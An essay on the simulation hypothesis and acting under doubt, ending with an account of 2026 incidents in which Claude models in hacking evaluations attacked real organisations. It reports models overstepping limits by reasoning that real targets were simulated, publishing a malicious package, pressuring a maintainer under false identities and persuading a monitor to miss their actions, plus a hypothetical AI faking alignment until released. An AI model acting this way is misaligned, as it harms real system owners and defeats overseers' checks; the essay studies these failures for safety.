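In his 2026 blog post *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues more directly for a low credence. His premises are that simulation scenarios have a lower prior than ordinary ones and that his evidence is more probable in an ordinary world. If both are true, he is probably not in a simulation.

Schwarz supports the low prior by comparing simulations to other hypotheses that fit all our evidence. Everything might turn into plum jam tomorrow, or he might be Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating a café. He thinks a rational person gives such possibilities negligible probability. Even if Chalmers is right that people in a simulation may not be wrong about tables and trees, Schwarz thinks a simulation still adds an unnecessary, unobserved layer of reality. He accepts that this begs the question against someone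 who believes in simulations, and thinks we shouldn't try to argue with skeptics on their own terms.

To support his other premise, Schwarz claims that most programs that produced experiences would produce poorer and more chaotic ones than his. He doesn't assume that simulators want coherent worlds, because the computers might have formed through random fluctuations. Like Huemer's similar argument about brains in vats, this argument is weak against a simulator who wants to deceive people. Schwarz says only that his evidence is "somewhat more likely" in an ordinary world, so his conclusion depends mostly on the low prior.

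To explain why counting doesn't overturn that prior, he returns to Boltzmann brains. Let Physics be everything we take ourselves to know about the physical world, including that we live on a planet. Let Boltzmann be the hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain. He reasons as follows:

1. P(Physics | Boltzmann) = 0, because Physics says that I live on a planet and a Boltzmann brain doesn't.
2. P(Boltzmann | Physics) is high, by indifference.
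3. Therefore P(Physics) must be low.

Line 1 is correct if P(Boltzmann) is above zero, and it implies that the probability of both hypotheses being true is zero. But then line 2 is false whenever P(Physics) is above zero, because P(Boltzmann | Physics) is zero. If P(Physics) is zero, P(Boltzmann | Physics) is undefined on the usual definition, which would require dividing by zero. The lines as written therefore can't establish that P(Physics) is low but not zero. A defender of indifference would also reject line 2, because Physics already includes the claim that I live on a planet, and indifference applies only between possibilities that the information leaves open.

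The argument can be repaired by separating what Physics says about the universe from what it says about me. Let Cosmos be the claim that the universe has its apparent laws and contains vast numbers of Boltzmann brains with experiences like mine. Suppose indifference makes P(Boltzmann | Cosmos) equal to 99.9%. Physics requires both that Cosmos is true and that I am not a Boltzmann brain, so

P(Physics) ≤ P(Cosmos) × 0.001 ≤ 0.001

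P(Physics) is now low, as Schwarz wanted. He says we must therefore either reject indifference or stop trusting our empirical methods, and he rejects indifference. But we could instead give Cosmos itself a low probability, as Carroll does. That means rejecting one kind of cosmological theory, and most of what we have learned by empirical methods might survive. Elga's example of the engineers is an argument against doing this with a near-zero prior, so Schwarz's choice to reject indifference is defensible, but the probabilities don't require it.

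Schwarz can answer the example of the engineers because he doesn't rule out worlds full of misled people, and gives a negligible probability only to being one of them. The drawback of this view is clearest in Dr. Evil's case. If the Philosophy Defence Force made a thousand duplicates and everyone followed Schwarz's advice, a thousand people would be confident and wrong, and only one would be right. Schwarz could reply that victims of demons are also wrong to trust their senses, and this gives the rest of us no reason to distrust ours. The reply is less convincing for somebody who knows that most people in his position are victims.

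### Simulators who want to change a prediction

Bostrom's simulators may have no interest in what the people inside believe. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, described simulators who create a world in order to influence someone's predictions. His argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer can carry out. The method considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each one a prior that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter starts with about a thousand times the weight. It then takes a weighted average of these programs' predictions.

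*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* calls the predictor's world Predictoria and describes a second, hypothetical world with simple laws, Adversaria. Life evolves in Adversaria, spreads and builds powerful computers. Its inhabitants want to influence other worlds, so they simulate predictors like the one in Predictoria and feed them the observations they would normally receive. At an important moment, the inhabitants change those observations. A program that describes Adversaria and then picks out one of these simulated predictors fits all the observations up to that moment. If the program is short enough, it will dominate the real predictor's forecasts, and the inhabitants of Adversaria can control those forecasts without contacting Predictoria.

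To describe Adversaria, such a program only has to state its laws and starting conditions, which produce the simulators and their plans without further instructions. This weakens the objection that the program should be longer because it has to describe Adversaria as well as Predictoria. The ordinary program also needs extra length to specify where in Predictoria the observations come from. The simulators can shorten that specification because they care only about predictors that make important decisions, which already excludes the insides of stars and clouds of dust.

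The result is sensitive to small differences in program length, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the ordinary program uses 500 bits for Predictoria's laws and 150 to find the predictor, or 650 in total. The rival program uses 100 bits for Adversaria, 500 to pick out a simulation with Predictoria's laws, and 30 to find the predictor, because the simulators have narrowed the search. Its total is 630, so it has about a million times the weight of the ordinary program. If Adversaria took 140 bits instead, the rival's total would be 670, and the ordinary program would have the advantage by the same factor. Nobody knows the real lengths well enough to say which program is shorter.

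The researcher Wei Dai argued that the number of simulations matters too. If Adversaria and Predictoria have the same laws and equally simple starting conditions, each simulation of Predictoria should have about the same weight as the original, and Adversaria could run a trillion of them. Whether the argument works depends on how a program specifies a location. If it lists coordinates, specifying each simulation may take about as many bits as specifying the original planet, so a trillion simulations would together have about a trillion times the original's weight. If a short description such as "the simulation" is enough when there is only one, specifying one of a trillion takes about 40 more bits, which cancels the advantage of running more.

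The post retracts an earlier objection to Christiano's argument, which was that a predictor with a good prior should take simulators only as seriously as they deserve. It does so because Solomonoff induction doesn't account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts. A predictor can exist only where there is enough order to build one. Solomonoff induction leaves this out, so it assigns its own location a lower probability than we would, and may accept an explanation that involves simulators too readily.

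The author still guesses that the prior wouldn't be manipulable in practice. Adversaria has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have a lot of computing power and contain inhabitants who care about influencing other worlds. If there are several such worlds, their inhabitants may have to coordinate, or their influences might cancel out. The predictor must be able to work out what they want. Each important moment that passes without interference is evidence against them, but this evidence may build up too slowly to protect early decisions. Wei Dai thinks it might not build up at all, because the simulators could keep restarting their simulations from the latest uninterrupted history.

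One critic pointed out in the comments on the post that a Solomonoff predictor can never lose more than about 650 bits of accuracy in total compared with a correct program of that length, however long it runs. Another participant replied that a manipulative program can predict perfectly for years and make its few errors on the decisions that matter. Both are right, because a limit on the total error doesn't restrict when the errors happen. Real AI systems would have to use approximations of Solomonoff induction or something quite different, and the author leaves open whether the argument applies to them.

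### An AI that suspects its world is a test

Simulators might also want to learn how the agent inside behaves. In *The Reverse Basilisk*, Dunning K. imagines an AI that has discovered it is in a simulated test and pretends to share its makers' goals until they release it. After its release, the AI can't be sure that the outside world is real, because it knows that its makers run simulations and might have put one test inside another. If the outside world is also a test and the AI reveals its goals there, its makers will shut it down. Dunning K. suggests that the AI might do better to keep pretending forever.

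The main critic in the discussion thinks a superintelligent AI would see through this by noticing tiny inconsistencies in the simulated world, so only a far more capable creator could fool it. But a creator that capable could work out the AI's goals by reading its program without running it, so it would not need a test. The AI could therefore infer that no one able to fool it would want to.

Others replied that predicting what a program will do is a different skill from building a convincing world, and may be harder. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide every interesting question about how an arbitrary program behaves. The critic answered that good programmers don't face arbitrary programs, because they write programs they can check. That is a fair reply about an ideal programmer, but human developers already test AI systems whose goals they can't determine from the code. The critic's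 argument also assumes that the AI knows what a real world looks like. An AI that has only seen a simplified world may have nothing to compare it with.

An AI could look for something that its testers would find hard to fake. One participant describes an AI that waits until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The factors are easy to check by multiplying them, but nobody is known to have found them. Seeing them would be evidence that the AI isn't in a test built with today's computers. A simulator with much better computers could supply them, so the check can rule out some testers but not all.

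Someone might simulate an AI for many other reasons, some more plausible than others. Developers do test how AI systems behave, so an AI has better evidence that testers exist than we have that ancestor simulations do. That is a reason to take ordinary tests seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that the whole apparent outside world is a test.

### What would put the credence near 0, 1/2 or 1

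Thomas's inequality can be adapted to compare these views. Let r be the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people like me, assuming that I'm not simulated. Let w be the weight I give to being any one simulated person, compared with being any one unsimulated person in the same world. Then

odds that I'm simulated ≥ w × r

Full indifference sets w at 1. Someone who has evidence against being simulated, or who shares Schwarz's view of skeptical scenarios, sets it lower.

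| w | r | Minimum probability that I'm simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 1 billion | 99.9% |

The credence that we are simulated can be near 1 even if simulations are unlikely. Given full indifference, a one in a thousand chance that there are a million simulated people for each unsimulated one is enough, provided that the estimate of that chance assumes we aren't simulated, as Thomas's does.

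A credence near 1/2 follows from indifference when there is exactly one known duplicate, as in Dr. Evil's case. That credence is harder to justify for simulations in general, because r, the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, would have to be close to 1, and estimates of r range from zero to very large numbers. The other way to reach 1/2 is to assign a 50% chance to the hypothesis that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated people, without first assuming that we aren't simulated. Bostrom reaches his own, lower credence in the same way.

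The credence could be near 0 because r is tiny. Someone might be almost certain that computers can't produce consciousness, or that no civilisation will ever run such simulations. They would have to be very sure, because even a one in 100 million chance of there being a million simulated people for each unsimulated one makes r equal to 0.01.

The other option is to reject indifference, but a small fixed w isn't enough, as the last row of the table shows. The weight has to shrink as the number of simulated people grows, so that the total probability of being one of them stays low. Schwarz's view requires this, although he gives no rule for it. A prior that gives a simulation less probability the more bits it takes to pick it out from the others would supply one. Either way, a credence near 0 also requires a low prior for worlds in which everyone like us is simulated, because the inequality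 doesn't cover those worlds.

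## Acting while the doubt remains

Someone who can't say whether the probability of being simulated is near 0 or near 1 still has to decide whether to go to work. Descartes could leave his doubts open because he was seeking knowledge, not deciding what to do. People who have to act can't wait for an answer, but the best choice is often the same whichever hypothesis is true.

### When the doubt makes no difference

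Suppose the warehouse viewer owns the goods, and the screen, which a forger may control, shows a lorry leaving. Phoning the night guard takes a minute. If the footage is genuine, the call may stop a theft, and if it is forged, the call may reveal that somebody is tampering with the camera. The viewer should therefore phone without first estimating the deception rate. But accusing the driver of theft would be right only if the footage is genuine.

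A perfectly fabricated world would produce the same experiences as an ordinary one. Eating lunch, for example, would end hunger in both. Someone who cared only about their own future experiences would therefore make the same choices however likely they thought fabrication was. The doubt can change a person's choices only if they also care about things they will never experience, such as whether the friend they are helping has feelings.

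### The break-even point

If the hypotheses do recommend different acts, an agent can compare expected losses. Suppose an act brings a gain G, and does harm H if its target is real but no harm if the target is simulated. If p is the agent's confidence that the target is simulated, the act is worth doing only if G > (1 − p)H, or

p > 1 − G/H

With a gain of 1 and a harm of 200, p has to exceed 99.5% to justify acting. An agent that is 99% sure should hold back, because acting has an expected gain of about 1 and an expected harm of 2.

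With a threshold this high, the agent also needs to know how far it can trust its own confidence. At 99.9% confidence, it would act and expect to gain 0.8. But if agents this confident are wrong one time in fifty, the expected result is a loss of 3.

The agent may also start above the threshold and fall below it. Suppose one hacking exercise in 10,000 is accidentally connected to real systems. An agent that knows only this is 99.99% sure that its target is simulated, and can reasonably begin. If it then sees something 100 times as likely on a real network as in an exercise, its confidence falls to 99%. It should now stop, even though the target is still almost certainly simulated.

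### Whether only real acts matter

A common piece of advice is to act as if the world is real, because nothing we do in a simulation matters. To test it, compare two acts. Let D be how much better the first act is than the second, which may depend on whether the world is real:

overall advantage = P(real) × D(real) + P(simulated) × D(simulated)

If D(simulated) is zero, the second term vanishes, and whichever act is better in a real world is better overall. Someone who is 99% sure of being in a simulation should still call an ambulance for an injured stranger, as long as the call would make no difference in a simulation.

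But what we do in a simulation may matter. The people in Bostrom's ancestor simulations are conscious, so helping an injured stranger there does some good. In that case, calling the ambulance is still the right advice, but the argument for it wrongly assumes that actions in a simulation don't matter. Similarly, an agent that refuses a harmless task in a test deprives its testers of information, and that information could be the gain of 1 in the break-even calculation. The argument is the limiting case where that gain is zero and the required confidence is 100%.

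In *How to Live in a Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson suggested that simulators might run simulations for entertainment, and might remove dull people or end a dull simulation early. Other things being equal, he advised anyone who may be simulated to care less about others, live more for today, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around them interested.

This advice depends on knowing the simulators' policy. Suppose a wedding guest is 90% sure that he is simulated and is considering an outrageous speech. He would lose friendships worth 1 if the world is real and nothing if it isn't. Some simulators would reward the speech with a benefit of 10, and others would punish it with a loss of 10. If 3% would reward it and 2% would punish it, the expected net benefit from simulators is 0.09, slightly less than the expected loss of 0.1 in friendships. If 4% would reward it, the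 net benefit is 0.18 and he should give the speech. Nobody can estimate the motives of simulators to within one percentage point, so he has little reason to do anything other than what would be sensible in a real world.

Dr. Evil has much better information about the people who may have made him, because they have told him what they will do. If he is Dup, the duplicate, he will be tortured unless he surrenders. If he is Dr. Evil, surrendering means losing his plan. Assuming he cares only about what happens to him and thinks he is equally likely to be either, he should surrender if the torture would be worse than losing the plan. If he doubts the message and thinks there is only a 10% chance that he is Dup, the torture would have to be more than nine times as bad. If he accepted the argument that only real acts matter, he would ignore the threat, which would be a mistake if he is Dup.

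### Threats that nobody can verify

That calculation takes the threat as given, but whether anyone sends Dr. Evil a threat may depend on how he responds to threats. If he surrenders to every such message, his enemies will keep sending them, whether or not they have made a duplicate.

Suppose that giving in to a demand does the victim 20 units of harm, and that a threat that is carried out does 150. With one genuine threat a year and no bluffs, giving in is much less harmful than refusing. But bluffers lose nothing by trying, and a reputation for giving in might attract ten of them a year. Giving in to all eleven demands would then do 220 units of harm, while refusing them all would do at most 150. Refusing may do even less, because some people who could carry out a threat will stop threatening someone who never gives in.

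Threats are also easy to enlarge. Suppose a stranger demands £5 and says that otherwise he will torture a million simulated people. A victim who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance he is telling the truth, and who would pay £5 to save one person, would be barely willing to pay. If the victim hesitates, the stranger can raise the number to a billion. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. An agent that compares expected losses is vulnerable to it unless the probability it gives to such a threat falls at least as fast as the threatened harm grows. There is some reason for the probability to fall, since any bluffer can name a larger number while fewer people could carry out the larger threat, but it is harder to show that it falls fast enough.

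Bluffing doesn't work against an agent that yields only to verified threats, so this policy attracts fewer bluffs. But refusing an unverified threat can lead to harm if the threat is genuine, and the policy doesn't deter a threatener who is unaware of it or would do the harm anyway. Decision theorists also disagree about whether an agent should stick to the policy once a threat has been made, since the policy can no longer prevent that threat.

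### What a check is worth

An agent deciding whether to act can often check first. A check is worthwhile only if the expected benefit of a better decision outweighs the time and effort the check takes. The table uses the act with a gain of 1 and a possible harm of 200. The imperfect check recognises 90% of real targets and mistakes 5% of simulated ones for real.

| Confidence that the target is simulated | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check | Value of the imperfect check |
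|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Hold back | 0.90 | 0 |
| 99% | Hold back | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 99.9% | Act | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 99.99% | Act | 0.02 | 0 |

The imperfect check doesn't help in the top and bottom rows because neither result would change the decision. An agent that starts at 90% and gets a reassuring result is only 98.8% sure, so it should hold back either way. One that starts at 99.99% and gets a warning is still 99.8% sure, so it should act either way. The check is most useful to an agent near the break-even point.

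These values assume that the check works equally well whoever is behind the target. If a deceiver supplies the answer, or the agent interprets it in light of what it already wants to do, the true value may be zero. The check must also be harmless, because an agent that attacks a system to test whether it is real has already taken the action it was trying to decide on.

### Three models that reached real systems

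AI models faced a decision of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Each test asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Nobody intended to deceive the models, but they received false information from a source they had good reason to trust.

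Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs, one organisation) | The company was real; in two runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | The internet might be real, but was probably simulated | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed |
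| An internal research model (one run) | The targets were part of the exercise, until it recognised one as real | Stopped |

The research model was the newest of the three. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would mean the models had not been given the right aims and behaviour.

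In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and revised that view. It had found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic also concluded that it shouldn't have relied on the models' own accounts to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

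Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes to see what would have altered the outcome. The research model's decision to stop was unusual. When they replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

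Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it had permission 75% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old had almost no effect on how often the model kept interacting with the company's system. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model needed to ask whether anyone had authorised the attack, since whether the target was real made no difference to its choice. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model always conceded that nobody had.

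### How Mythos 5 reasoned its way past the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be an attack if the internet were real, and wrote that this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". According to Anthropic, it then gave two reasons for thinking the internet was simulated. The first was that it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, although they were genuine. The second was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

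Neither observation was good evidence of staging, because both were roughly as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Developers train models on text that ends at a certain date and deploy them later, so a model on the real internet would normally encounter dates later than its training data and some unfamiliar certificates.

Mythos 5 never reconsidered its belief that the internet it was using wasn't real. When automated security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise, much as Angleton's followers took each new witness for a KGB plant. Realistic details didn't prove that the internet was real, since designers of such exercises often include them. But with stakes this high, the model needed to be nearly certain that the target wasn't real before acting.

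To test whether the model could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described the evidence as a sign of the real internet after only three of its actions, or about 1%.

In one exchange, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less, though it had received no new evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that going ahead brings a gain of 1 either way and a harm of 200 if the target is real. The expected loss is then 9 at a probability of 5%, and still 1 at a probability of 1%. The model didn't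 attempt any such comparison.

The agent's stated probability seems to have had little influence on what it did. In one set of replays, added signs of reality raised the share in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. A single line stating that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

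A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The same pattern appeared in a separate test in July by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using false identities to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic later replayed that run, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). A warning about harm to real people, placed before the attack began, reduced the share of replays in which the model started it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% if it saw explicit evidence that the people were real. Kumari adds in *Anthropic's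 Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged the risk of harm and carried on.

These results suggest that an agent should decide before it starts what would make it stop, while it can weigh the evidence without having to justify earlier actions. They also suggest that stopping should be easy. The researchers told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays from shortly after its intended target had gone offline, it gave up within four turns every time. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

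A second observer may not help if it relies on the agent's account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

The most detailed account of these incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees, for an initial eight weeks. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered the company's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

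### Behaving the same way in tests and in real use

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing or observing it. Claude should also be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and consider what would be at stake if it were real.

An agent that follows this rule does no more harm when it is wrong about whether it is in a test. It also has less reason to convince itself that a target is simulated, because believing this wouldn't permit it to do anything new. If it behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognition also no longer distorts the rate of misbehaviour that testers measure.

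The rule could prevent a lot of useful testing if it meant treating every target as somebody's real property. Suppose one exercise in 10,000 is accidentally real and, as before, each exercise has a gain of 1 and attacking a real target does a harm of 200. Refusing all 10,000 would avoid a harm of 200 but give up gains of 10,000, and developers would learn very little about their models' dangerous abilities. But professional security testers routinely attack real systems with the owner's permission. A model can apply the same standard to exercises and real systems by attacking only what its instructions authorise. This requires instructions that specify what is in scope, and according to Anthropic, none of the prompts in the four incidents did.

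Even with clear instructions, a more cautious model is sometimes less useful. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its results on safety tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model with more training of this kind had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

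Someone who wants to obstruct the agent can also exploit its caution. If it stops whenever a message claims that a system is real, anyone can stop it by sending such a message. In a test, stopping the agent wastes a run, but it could do serious damage if the agent were defending a hospital's network.

Consistency isn't enough to make an agent safe, either. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and attacked it anyway, so in that respect it treated a real company as it would have treated a simulated one. The rule helps only if the agent's consistent behaviour is acceptable in the real world.

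Anthropic's newer models still don't follow the rule reliably. In 150 runs of a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had stated that the environment was fake, which is the exception the rule is meant to exclude. They were right that it was fake, and the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how often either model would make the same mistake on a real network.
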